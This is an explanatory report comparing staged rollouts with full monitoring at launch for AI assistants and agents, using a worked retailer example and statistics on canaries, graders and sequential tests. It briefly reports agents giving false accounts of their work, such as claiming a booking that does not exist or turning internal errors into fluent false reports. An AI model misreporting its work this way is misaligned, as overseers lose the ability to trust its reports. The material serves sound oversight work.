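# Staged rollout with growing monitoring versus full monitoring at launch for AI applications

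## What are the choices when an AI application launches?

An AI application is a product built around an AI model, such as a chatbot that answers a shop's customers. Another example is an agent, which works through a task in several steps and chooses when to search a database, send a message or run a program. Both now usually use a large language model, which generates text in response to text. Before launch, the team must decide how many people will get the application at first and how much of its behaviour to monitor.

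A team launching an AI application can change exposure and coverage independently. Exposure is the share of all traffic that the new system serves. Coverage is the share of the new system's sessions that a monitor examines, where a session is one conversation or one agent task. An Australian government standard for AI systems treats them as separate duties. *Statement 35* requires agencies to phase a release in, for instance by splitting traffic between the old version and the new one. *Statement 38* requires them to monitor performance, system health, safety and costs, with no reference to how many users the system has.

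Teams disagree about how widely to release an AI application at launch and how much to monitor it. In a staged rollout, a team releases the system to a growing share of users or traffic and decides before each increase whether to go ahead. It may also expand monitoring in stages, starting with a few monitors or a small sample of sessions and adding more as it learns what goes wrong. Full monitoring at launch means every planned monitor is running on all sessions when the first outside user arrives.

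### Four combinations

Suppose a retailer builds a customer-service assistant that answers questions about orders, looks up accounts and can issue refunds. Suppose also that one session in 10,000 ends in a serious failure, such as refunding the wrong person or showing one customer another customer's address. At full exposure, the assistant would handle 200,000 sessions a day, and 20 of them would end in serious failures. At 1% exposure, it would handle 2,000 sessions a day, with a serious failure about once every five days.

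| | Partial monitoring (here, 5% of sessions) | Full monitoring (every planned monitor, all sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Few users (1% exposure) | 2,000 sessions a day, 100 examined | 2,000 sessions a day, all examined |
| Many users (100% exposure) | 200,000 sessions a day, 10,000 examined | 200,000 sessions a day, all examined |

A team can combine a staged rollout with full monitoring at launch by starting with 1% of its customers and examining everything the assistant does for them. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which proposes a checking system for business AI, takes this approach. In its design, a new version takes perhaps 10% of live traffic while the old one serves the rest, and the same continuous scoring runs on both. The dispute is therefore over whether monitoring should start with a partial set of checks and expand with experience, or whether the full set should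 be in place before launch, however few the users.

Few people argue for launching to everyone with little monitoring, but it may be common. According to figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, actively monitor their live AI systems for accuracy, drift (a gradual change in inputs or behaviour) and misuse.

"Partial" monitoring can mean that a team runs only one of its monitors on every session, or all of them on a few sessions. Each monitor therefore has its own coverage. The retailer, for example, could check 100% of sessions automatically and have a person read 0.1% of them.

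### Why behaviour needs watching

Conventional software often fails visibly. When a web service breaks, it returns an error code or slows down, and engineers can see this on their dashboard. But if the retailer's assistant invents a refund policy, the reply still arrives on time, in good English, with a code that means success. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that a traditional program throws an exception at the point where it fails, while an agent can fail silently, and an early bad decision may only become visible many steps later.

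Even the assistant's own account of its work is weak evidence. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a session from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a monitor that reads only the conversation would count that session as a success.

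Testing before launch catches some of this without harming anyone, but tests only partly resemble real use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, point out that most of these tests take place in controlled settings and that a model may respond differently to the same input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world performance. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong scores on benchmarks (standard test sets) still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

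Many teams have no such test set. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in live or pilot use and found that 75% worked without a formal benchmark, relying instead on user feedback, live comparisons and production monitoring. Practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) said their first line of evaluation was informal "vibe checks", and often dismissed conventional automated metrics as "bordering on useless". Machine-learning engineers had a similar complaint before chatbots became common. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) recruited 18 of them in 2021 and 2022, and titled the resulting paper *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*.

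### What monitoring consists of

Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement of a system in at least partial working operation. For an AI application it usually draws on some mix of these:

- Logging keeps a record of each session: the user's messages, the model's replies, the tools it called and what they returned.
- Service metrics track response times, error rates and running costs. They reveal an outage quickly and a wrong answer hardly ever.
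- Automated graders are models that score outputs against written criteria, such as whether a reply matches the retailer's refund policy. Anthropic rates them as flexible and able to handle open-ended tasks, but their scores vary between runs and need calibrating against human judgment. Simple coded rules are cheaper and more consistent, and they trip over valid answers that the programmer did not foresee.
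- Safety classifiers are models that sort inputs or outputs into harmless and harmful, for example to flag abuse or leaked personal data.
- User reports include complaints and thumbs-down clicks. They can surface problems that nobody anticipated, but few users send them, and those who do rarely explain what went wrong.
- Human review means that staff or outside experts read sessions. Among the 31 respondents who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate a deployed agent, 74% relied on people to check its work.

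Teams often chain these together. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a model grade its confidence in each response, then send experts the doubtful responses and a random sample of the confident ones. The sample helps experts catch cases where the model was confident but wrong. A grader's recall is the share of the failures it examines that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. A monitor that runs on every session has 100% coverage but may still have poor recall.

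There is no agreed complete set of monitors for an AI application. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was often unclear what to monitor and how, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Full monitoring at launch can therefore only mean running every monitor the team planned. If nobody thought to check whether the assistant gives out other customers' addresses, the team will miss that failure even if it runs its whole plan from the first day.

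Recording, analysing and intervening are three different jobs. A team might log all 2,000 of its early sessions, examine 100 of them, and act on two. Only the 100 count towards coverage. The unread logs detect nothing, but the team can go back to them once it knows what to look for, and not having them can delay a diagnosis. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving Anthropic's research agent, which sends several subordinate agents to search in parallel. Users reported that it missed readily available information. The team could not tell whether bad queries, poor choice of sources or broken tools were to blame until it added production tracing, a step-by-step record of each run. Users found the problem, as an advocate of growing monitoring would expect, but the diagnosis depended on tracing that the team could have had from the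 start.

A blocking monitor can stop an output or action before it takes effect. For example, it might hold any refund above $100 until an employee approves it. An after-the-fact monitor reviews sessions once they have happened, perhaps overnight. It cannot recall a payment, but it can shorten the detection delay, which is the time from the first failure to when the team learns of it. Each blocking check adds waiting time, and each false alarm delays a customer with a legitimate request. Many agents have time for such checks. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, though a live chat with an impatient customer allows less time. Huo and colleagues advise organisations to decide before deployment which of an agent's decisions need human approval first, which need review afterwards, and which need neither.

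### Forms of limited release

The most cautious way to test a new system on live traffic is shadow mode, in which the system receives real requests and the team records its outputs without showing them to users. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk clinical and research uses, because staff can judge the outputs with no risk to patients. Monitors can also run in shadow mode. For example, a blocking classifier can log the replies it would have stopped while letting them through. Shadow mode is less informative for conversational products, because the customer's second message responds to the old system's reply and the team can't see where the new system's first answer would have led. The retailer would also have to disconnect the shadow copy from the payment system, or it would issue every refund twice.

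Staff use comes next. The teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews released agents to their own employees first because errors do less harm there and experts are nearby to oversee the agents. Employees were still the main users of 52% of the deployed agents in the survey. They are forgiving testers, but they know the company's products and are unlikely to write like an angry customer with a missing parcel. An invited release adds chosen outsiders, who usually know the application is unfinished.

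A canary is a small slice of live traffic that gets the new version while the team compares it with the old one. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance for engineers who keep services running, describes a faulty release that fails 20% of the requests it handles. Releasing it to 5% of traffic instead of all traffic cuts the failures from 20% of all requests to 1%, but engineers could overlook such a small rise unless they plot the two versions separately. Scores from behavioural monitors are also of little use if the dashboard averages the assistant's scores with those of the system it replaces. If a first launch has no earlier version to compare with, the retailer might use its human agents as the baseline.

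*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests trying a change to the model's instructions on 5–10% of traffic and watching response times, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. For the retailer, 5% of traffic over 48 hours is 20,000 sessions, with an average of two serious failures. Whether anyone notices those failures depends on recall and coverage.

Percentage increases extend the canary in steps, for instance from 1% to 5%, then 25%, then everyone. Before each step, the team checks a gate, which is a condition it wrote down in advance. If the results are bad, the team can roll back, returning users to the previous version. Google advises using a small first stage to catch obvious problems, such as crashes, and larger later stages to measure subtler effects with more confidence. Teams can also use several of these forms in a row. For example, *Behavioral Consistency in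 Machine Learning* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with offline checks, then moves to shadow traffic, a canary and full release.

### Who learns and who pays

Except in shadow mode, each of these forms exposes real people to behaviour the team has not fully seen. This helps the team find some failures that no tester would have anticipated, because customers misspell product names, paste in whole email threads, change their minds halfway and try to talk the assistant into discounts. But the failures reach the first users before the team knows about them, and Anthropic's guide lists this "reactive" quality as a drawback of production monitoring in general. Invited testers have agreed to a risk like this, but customers in a canary often don't know they are in one.

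Lower exposure reduces the daily harm and how much the team learns each day in the same proportion. At 1% exposure, the retailer's customers suffer one serious failure every five days instead of 20 a day, but the team may also wait five days for its first chance to see one. A small release still limits the harm done while the team reacts. If the team takes a day to stop a failure after learning of it, about 20 more customers are harmed at full exposure, whereas at 1% there is roughly a one in five chance that even one more is harmed.

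## Why would a team add monitoring gradually?

A retailer that opens its assistant to 1% of customers limits the harm the assistant can do, but must still decide how many of its planned monitors to have running at launch. Supporters of growing monitoring would start with a few. They argue that nobody can list the right monitors before real users arrive, and that a team can only tune an automated grader on real output. They also expect untuned monitors to raise more false alarms than staff can handle, and note that a team learns nothing from use while it delays launch to finish its monitors.

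### Failures that nobody listed

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends the gradual approach. It advises teams to start with guardrails (checks on what goes into or comes out of an agent) for data privacy and content safety, and to add others as they find real failures. Under this plan, the retailer would launch with a filter for leaked addresses and add a check for invented refund policies after a customer first tried to claim a refund under one.

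In June 2020, OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The company expected misuse such as political disinformation and, with its code-writing model Codex, malware, and it built its detection around those risks. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it then stopped hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. As an early safeguard, OpenAI had also capped the length of the text GPT-3 could produce, because earlier influence operations had relied on long articles, but in a pilot study the caps had little effect on policy violations.

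A small experiment also offers some support for this approach. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for a working system of AI agents, built from records of past incidents in which the system had turned an internal error into a fluent, false report. In offline tests, the monitor flagged all six known failures and raised no alarm on four harmless outputs, but it missed all four failures of a new kind. The samples are tiny, and one developer built the system, the monitor and the test.

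MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, tried to catch unforeseen problems with five broad graders that compared each response with every instruction in force. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that even the best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of test cases, compared with a median of 0.04% for the company's 21 narrower graders. They now think it is more productive to pick the most important instructions and write a grader for each.

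So teams tend to add a specific monitor after the failure it detects has already happened. But someone has to notice that failure first. In the system Wu studied, people found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output as a user would, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. A team can start that kind of reading on the first day. OpenAI's guide for agent builders also describes human intervention as especially important early in deployment, and recommends that people oversee sensitive or irreversible actions, such as large refunds, until the agent has proved reliable.

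The team also needs records from the first day. Huo and colleagues advise organisations to set up recording of an agent's full runs before deployment, to make the records searchable by task, date and outcome, and to keep them at least as long as the rollout lasts. If the retailer writes a new monitor in week three, it can run that monitor on the records from weeks one and two and find the customers the failure has already affected. However, reading output would miss some failures, since 16 of the 24 incidents that Wu labelled left no sign in the text users saw, for example because a process had died without warning. Ordinary checks that each job started and finished would catch some of these, and a team can write those checks without waiting for users.

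### Criteria that change as people read

Even when a team knows what it wants to check, it may not know exactly what should count as a failure. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes nine practitioners building automated checks for a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Their tool proposed criteria, had them mark outputs as good or bad, and selected the checks that best matched their marks. The participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they revised those criteria as they went. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Others added criteria when they saw a new type of bad answer.

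The researchers called this criteria drift, and doubted that more time would end it, because people were adapting their standards to whatever the model produced. *RubricCraft* (2026), a later paper on grading, names the study as its closest precedent. Criteria that nobody has tested against real outputs can also make a grader too harsh. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared hand-written and machine-generated checks, using the same judges and outputs, and traced the extra strictness to requirements unrelated to the task.

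A separate test of the tool shows that a grader calibrated on few examples can be inaccurate. Shankar and colleagues gave it 16 marked outputs for each of two tasks. For product descriptions, the checks it selected caught 73% of the bad outputs but failed 39% of the good ones. For information drawn from medical conversations, they caught only 33% of the bad outputs and failed 10% of the good ones.

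This is good evidence that a team should read outputs before it trusts a grader. It is weaker evidence that the team must launch first, because the nine practitioners changed their minds while reviewing outputs that no customer had received. One suggested that the tool make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The retailer could get such examples before launch by running last year's customer emails through its assistant. It would still have more to learn after launch, when customers reply to the assistant and take conversations in directions that the old emails didn't. But the study doesn't show how much more, because it covered nine experienced developers for up to 40 minutes each and ended before deployment.

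Anthropic uses different checks at different stages. Automated tests run mainly before launch and after every change. Production monitoring starts at launch to detect drift and unexpected failures, while live comparisons between versions start only once there is enough traffic. People read a sample of transcripts every week, and more formal human studies are used to calibrate the graders. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first relied on feedback from staff and users, then added tests for narrow issues such as concision, and later for more complex ones such as over-engineering.

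Yet Anthropic advises other teams to start early, with 20 to 50 simple test tasks drawn from real failures. It warns that a team that waits will have to work out what success means from a system already in use. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, warn against adopting generic metrics or full automation before reading one's own data. A team can do much of that reading, and much of the automation that follows, before launch.

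### Alarms that staff stop reading

Suppose the retailer's new grader has a false alarm rate of 1%. At full exposure, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day and at most 20 genuine ones. Employees would have to open at least a hundred alarms, on average, to find one real failure, and they would soon stop checking them.

Over six months, MagicSchool's graders made 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 failures. Rohlfs and colleagues had a second model re-examine the flags, and it failed to confirm 94% of them. When a supplier upgraded the model behind the grader for factual accuracy, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate before they could be sure that the product had not got worse.

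The team then tuned 21 graders. It rewrote the criteria so that only clear and material failures counted, chose the best model for each grader, and for most graders required several runs of the same model to agree before raising a flag. On a benchmark of 2,482 invented cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and precision, the share of flags that point to a real failure, rose from 0.6% to 49%. The tuned graders also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written to test them. Both results probably overstate how well the system works, because the team measured the improvement on the same benchmark it had used for tuning and had deliberately made the severe failures unmistakable.

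The alarm problem is real, but MagicSchool reduced it using synthetic cases, and a new team could do similar initial tuning before launch. Rohlfs and colleagues caution that invented cases may underrepresent contested or culturally specific failures, so some of the tuning has to wait for live traffic.

For a blocking monitor, the team can do this second round of tuning in shadow mode, where the monitor only logs what it would have stopped. Staff review the logged cases to count the false alarms, and read a random sample of the rest to look for missed failures. They adjust the monitor and repeat until it meets conditions the team wrote down beforehand, then let it block. Shankar and colleagues point out that a check that live replies must pass has to have few false alarms, because each one can force the model to try again while the user waits.

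*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for screening what agents do, warns against scoring a new monitor by how often it agrees with an older blocking monitor that is already running. When the two disagree, the session is worth investigating, but the older monitor may be the one that is wrong, so the team needs examples that somebody has judged independently.

Wu's monitor went through such a trial. On its first live run in shadow mode it produced a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed, and the next 26 days were clean. Wu had set the conditions for switching it on before looking at the data. Once on, it could alert a person and affect quality scores, but it never blocked anything. It flagged nothing in the next 12 days, so Wu reported its precision as undefined. A monitor that flags nothing may have had nothing to find, or it may have missed every failure. When failures are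 rare, shadow mode exposes false alarms much sooner than missed failures, which is why teams also need planted failures like MagicSchool's. Wu instead used real past incidents, and switched off the monitor's rules to confirm that it then missed the incidents they guarded against. The monitor also had ten silent failures of its own during development, including one in which switching it on had no effect.

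While a monitor is in shadow mode, whatever it would have stopped still reaches customers. The retailer could limit this by having an employee approve every refund above $100 until the automated check has been shown to be reliable enough to block refunds.

A small release also makes false alarms easier to handle. At 1% exposure, the same grader would raise about 20 false alarms a day, and one person could read them all. Checking only 5% of those sessions would cut the false alarms to about one a day, but it would reduce the number of real failures caught by the same factor. Running 20 such graders on every session would produce about 400 false alarms a day, so the retailer would have good reason to turn on alerts for one grader at a time, starting with those that detect the most serious failures. The others could still run on every session and log their results.

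### What waiting costs

If the retailer spends six months finishing its monitors before launch, it won't see what real customers do during that time, and some of the monitors will turn out to target the wrong problems. GPT-3 is the usual precedent for starting sooner. OpenAI began with a private beta for a small group and kept a waiting list until November 2021, about 17 months after launch. OpenAI (2021) said it could end the list because its safeguards had improved. By then it offered developers a free content filter, reviewed their applications before they went live and monitored for misuse. If OpenAI had built all its detection before admitting anyone, it would probably have prepared for disinformation and still been surprised by the medical spam.

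But OpenAI limited the number of users while its monitoring was immature, and it banned uses it could not monitor well. It still banned adult content when it ended the waiting list, because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. In 2022, OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse for which it lacked a clear policy. Both accounts are the company's own, and neither gives figures for the misuse that got through in those 17 months. The precedent supports learning from a small group while the monitors improve, but not launching widely with few monitors.

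Early monitoring does not always cause a long delay. In a guide to governing agents, OpenAI tells developers to build in guardrails, records and oversight "from day one", and argues that doing so lets pilots reach full production in weeks instead of quarters.

### Monitoring an unfinished system

Teams also have reason to change monitoring over time because a badly assembled system can hide the errors that a later monitor should find. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested this on an agent system for auditing. They generated 120 bundles of ten accounting documents each for fictional manufacturers. Twenty bundles were clean. The other 100 each contained one planted error, such as a total that didn't add up or a date out of sequence, and had a clean twin for comparison, which made 220 runs in total.

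The researchers chose an immature system with two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents with one another received nothing to compare. Their monitors, which used only fixed rules and statistics, produced 10,453 findings, with 10,210 classed as minor and 243 as critical. These findings did not separate the runs with planted errors from the clean ones. The invoice defect alone set off about 46 findings in every run, whatever the documents contained.

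Boston and colleagues propose that monitoring should serve different purposes as a system matures. At first it shows which parts are broken or disconnected. After engineers repair those, it can detect errors in individual tasks, and later it can track how often failures occur and how well the repairs hold. They conclude that teams should deploy monitoring early because the first problems it finds are the ones to fix first, even though this progression seems to support adding monitoring gradually.

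The 243 critical findings are less impressive than they sound, because 220 came from a single check that compared how many documents the system should have processed with how many it did. The researchers explain in a footnote that this check fired on every run because the simulator had counted hidden files created by macOS. The other 23 came from a monitor that looked for runs in which the system had extracted unusually little information.

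The invoice defect showed up in every run on invented documents, so a team could find it in almost any sample, even before it had users. The 23 scattered findings would be easier to miss, since a 5% sample of the runs would have contained only about one of them. The monitor that found them works by comparing each run with all the others, so on the first day of a launch it would have nothing to compare. Monitors of that type have to start late, or at least their results will mean little until enough sessions have accumulated.

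The experiment doesn't support much more than this, because it used synthetic data, one audit procedure and one system, and tested only the first of the three stages. The researchers also knew the defects in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that the monitors would have led a team to a defect it had not suspected. Four of the five authors work at Reins AI, a company in the field.

### New monitors later, or fewer sessions now?

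Criteria drift and unforeseen failures are good reasons to add new kinds of monitor after launch, because the retailer can't write a check for a failure it hasn't imagined, and it will want to revise the checks it has. False alarms are instead a good reason to delay giving a monitor the power to block a reply or alert staff.

None of these reasons justifies examining fewer sessions with the monitors that already work. If the team doesn't yet know what goes wrong, any session it skips may contain a problem the team hasn't seen. Wanting to launch soon doesn't justify a small sample either, because a grader that works on 100 sessions will also run on 2,000 without a new design. The cost of running the grader could justify one, but that cost is lowest when there are few users. Suppose the retailer can afford to grade 10,000 sessions a day. At 1% exposure it has only 2,000 and can grade them all,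 while at full exposure the same budget covers 5%. A team with a fixed budget should therefore start with high coverage and let it fall as the release expands, rather than start with a small sample and add to it.

Few teams could read 2,000 conversations a day. The retailer's staff might instead read every session that triggers an alarm and 50 others chosen at random, then add monitors for any surprising behavior they find.

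## How does a staged rollout decide whether to expand?

The assistant is open to 1% of customers, with monitors running on every session, and the retailer has to decide at each gate whether to let more people in. Google uses the term "control" for the part of the service that the canary is compared with. At this first launch, the control is the retailer's human agents working during the same hours as the assistant.

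### From shadow mode to every customer

The retailer's plan might look like this:

| Step | What the team compares | Gate for the next step | Who approves | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The assistant's hidden first replies with the human agents' real ones | Reviewers rate the drafts no worse, and none reveals another customer's data | Product manager | Stop the copy; customers notice nothing |
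| Staff | Staff sessions with written limits | Lookups and refunds work, and a rehearsed rollback succeeds | Product manager and head of customer service | Close the staff version |
| 1%, two days | 2,000 sessions a day with an equal group served by human agents | No jump in errors, complaints or poor answers; the team can explain every serious failure | The same two | Send new chats to human agents, who also take over open ones |
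| 5%, one week | 10,000 sessions a day with an equal group | Poor answers stay within an agreed margin of the human agents' rate | The same two | As at 1% |
| 25%, one week | 50,000 sessions a day with an equal group | The margin holds for each large group of customers, and systems and reviewers keep up | The same two and the engineers who run the service | As at 1% |
| 100% | All sessions with written limits | None, but the limits stay in force | Nobody; the engineer on call can roll back alone | As at 1%, while enough human agents remain |

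The control stays the same size as the canary, even while most customers are still talking to human agents. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber that does this to avoid Simpson's paradox, in which pooled data show a difference that doesn't appear in any of the parts. Suppose two versions are equally good, and both give 2% poor answers on Friday and 4% on Saturday, when the questions are harder. If the new version gets 1% of traffic on Friday and 50% on Saturday, and the old one gets the rest, the pooled rates are about 4.0% for the new version and 2.7% for the old.

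Google advises picking the few measures that best reflect problems users notice, perhaps a dozen at most. Each extra measure adds to the chance of a false alarm. If 12 unrelated measures each have a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring the process as well as the result, such as how often the agent breaks a constraint.

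The gates also need absolute limits, because a bad canary can worsen the control group's results too. If the assistant overloads the order database with lookups, the human agents also slow down, and the difference between the groups stays small. At 100%, there is no control group, so the team can only compare results from before and after the rollout, which Google considers risky because so much else changes over time.

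At LinkedIn, reliability engineers and other stakeholders review and approve a rollout plan once, according to Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) in *SQR* (speed, quality and risk). The plan's settings then freeze, and software makes each increase that the rules allow. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, also asks for an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop. The retailer could let the on-call engineer stop the assistant without asking anyone, but require two signatures to expand it.

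The team should be able to roll back by changing one setting that controls which customers get the assistant, but this won't recover refunds already issued. Lonkar recommends working out in advance which actions can't be reversed and restricting those more tightly. The team also needs a saved copy of anything the new version may alter, such as the assistant's memory of past customers, and a procedure for correcting records in other systems. Rolling back from full exposure would also require enough human agents to take back 200,000 sessions a day, which the retailer won't have if it has let most of them go.

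Some experimental evidence supports rehearsing this process. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put upgrades for simulated robots through a sandbox, shadow mode, a gate and live monitoring. Shadow mode exposed 40% of the regressions (changes for the worse) that sandbox tests had missed. Rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after activation.

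Teams can now buy many of the tools they need to compare versions. According to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026), the monitoring company Datadog lets engineers compare versions of an agent on production traffic. Techzine's *Datadog launches Experiments for A/B testing in observability* describes a Datadog product that shows such comparisons alongside business figures and monitoring data. The team still has to decide how large a difference between versions it will accept.

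### How many sessions a comparison needs

Suppose the human agents give poor answers in 2% of sessions, and the team wants to know whether the assistant's rate is 3%. Two equally good versions will rarely score exactly the same, so the sample must be large enough to tell a real gap from chance. The team accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of one percentage point (the power). The usual formula gives the number of graded sessions for each version:

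n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,800

The first bracket depends on the two chosen error rates, and the second depends on how much the scores vary. Because the divisor is the gap squared, detecting a gap half as wide takes nearly four times as many sessions.

At 5% exposure, the assistant handles 10,000 sessions a day. With full coverage, the team has the 3,800 graded sessions it needs in about nine hours. With 1% coverage, it grades 100 a day and needs 38 days. If the assistant really is worse, customers receive about 38 extra poor answers before the sample is complete with full coverage, and about 3,800 with 1% coverage. The control needs as many graded sessions, so a retailer that can grade only 10,000 a day across both groups would need about 18 hours.

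Xu and colleagues report that people at LinkedIn often assume, wrongly, that a small stage always does little damage. In their example, a change cuts revenue by 1%. Running it at 10% exposure for two weeks loses as much revenue as 1.4 days at full exposure, and the team still can't detect the loss. Running it at 50% for two days loses as much as one day at full exposure, and is enough for the team to detect the loss.

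Even a large number of sessions can still mislead if they cover only nine hours. Customers may ask different things at weekends, and Xu and colleagues warn that a one-day test over-represents heavy users. Some reactions also fade as people get used to a change. LinkedIn therefore keeps experiments at their main measuring stage for at least a week. That stage usually covers 50% of traffic, which allows the most precise comparison with the rest. The retailer can measure at 5% because the number of sessions it can grade is what limits its precision.

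Even a full week may be unusual, such as the week before Christmas. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) studies models whose live data shift during the comparison, and treats test length and rollback margin as settings to experiment with. The one-week minimum applies only to expanding, so the team should stop the assistant right away if it is clearly doing harm, even on the first afternoon.

### Looking at the results every day

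To stop early, a team has to check the results before all the data are in, but the formula above assumes that it checks only once. Chance differences come and go as data arrive, so a team that checks daily and acts on the first "significant" result is more likely to act on a difference that isn't real. *Profit over Proxies* (2025) puts the risk of a false positive at over 20% after ten checks, instead of 5%. In a simulation for *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) that checked results after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, ordinary tests found a non-existent effect in about 35% of runs.

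*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix's canary tool used statistical tests meant for a single look at the data, but developers ran them repeatedly to catch problems sooner.

A sequential test allows for repeated looks. Uber's version keeps a running ratio of how well the data fit "there is some difference" compared with "there is none". If the versions are equally good, the ratio behaves like a gambler's stake in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts, so a team that raises the alarm only when the ratio reaches 20 keeps its false alarms to 5%. Zhao and colleagues turn this into a margin of error around the observed difference:

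± √[ V(V + τ)/τ × (−2 ln α − ln(V/(V + τ))) ]

Here V is the variance of the observed difference, α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, and τ is the square of the difference the team expects. For the retailer, with 3,800 graded sessions per version and an expected gap of one point, the margin is about 1.1 points, compared with 0.7 for an ordinary test. An 80% chance of detecting the gap now takes about 6,100 sessions per version, by Zhao and colleagues' approximation. Collecting them takes around 15 hours at 5% exposure with full coverage, a modest wait for being able to check the results every hour.

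Returning customers complicate this, because ten sessions from one person are not ten independent pieces of evidence. When Zhao and colleagues ran hourly checks on a week of real data, the sequential test gave too many false alarms until they corrected for repeat sessions. They split users into ten groups and recalculated the result with each group left out in turn, to estimate how much it varied. All their corrected versions of the test kept the false alarm rate below 5%.

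An always-valid test, which permits endless checking, may be wasteful when the team has a deadline. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) fixed the last day in advance and allowed a decision on any day from the fifth. On about 2,000 online tests at Meta, their design took an average of 8 days instead of 14, with a false positive rate near the 10% target. They left a comparison with always-valid tests to a later paper, so they haven't measured the waste.

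Perini and colleagues also found that experiment owners often keep a test running after it has met the rule for stopping. Delaying a launch only loses time, but continuing to run a failing version gives it more chances to cross the launch threshold by luck. The researchers propose that software enforce the decision. A retailer could have software enforce only decisions to stop a failing version and let managers delay an expansion for as long as they like.

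### What a pass has to prove

A canary may raise no alarm simply because the team has too little data. Suppose the retailer grades 100 sessions a day for a week and expands if it finds no significant difference. A version with 3% poor answers would pass nearly four times in five.

LinkedIn accepts some of this risk. In the stages before 50%, if a week of data is inconclusive, its system assumes the change has no effect and recommends expanding. LinkedIn tolerates a 20% chance of wrongly judging a risky change safe because it can identify bad experiments quickly. When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments, the rule recommended expanding 58% of them after one day, and using the full week's data never reversed that recommendation. This is good evidence that the rule is stable, but both results used the same measures, so both would miss any effect those measures don't capture.

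Lonkar takes the opposite default to LinkedIn's and keeps the old version when the result is inconclusive. A new version passes only if it is worse than the old one by no more than an agreed margin, even at the pessimistic end of the uncertainty range. If the assistant is exactly as good as the human agents, the retailer needs about 3,100 graded sessions per version for an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point rise, and about 12,300 to rule out a half-point rise. An assistant that can pay out money should have to pass this test, though LinkedIn's default is suitable for a change such as a new font colour.

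Once the assistant has passed, the team must choose the size of the next step. Zhao and colleagues compared fixed daily steps with a rule that picks the largest step for which the risk of exceeding a set loss stays near 10%. In trials on real Uber data with an artificial fault, the rule detected the fault after 44 hours on average, compared with 52 to 58 hours for fixed steps. It also released harmless features sooner. Zhao and colleagues still advise teams to begin with fixed steps, which are easier to build and understand.

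### What language models add

The retailer should assign each customer, rather than each message, to one version and keep that assignment when the customer comes back the next day. Google notes that a canary's response can change what the same client asks next, and if that request goes to the control, the control's results change too. In a conversation, every reply affects the customer's next message in this way.

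Automated graders add errors. If the retailer's grader has 70% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, a true rise from 2% to 3% appears as a rise from about 2.4% to 3.1%, and the sample needed to detect it grows from 3,800 to about 8,700 sessions per version. A grader that scores one version too generously is worse, because more data won't correct the bias. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten updates, with a grader that overrated new versions by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that used the grader's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of them. Measuring the grader's bias on a separate sample and subtracting it prevented every such mistake, but with 5,000 observations per sample the corrected rule accepted only 66% of the good updates. In another run, the separate sample understated the bias, and the corrected rule accepted harmful updates every time.

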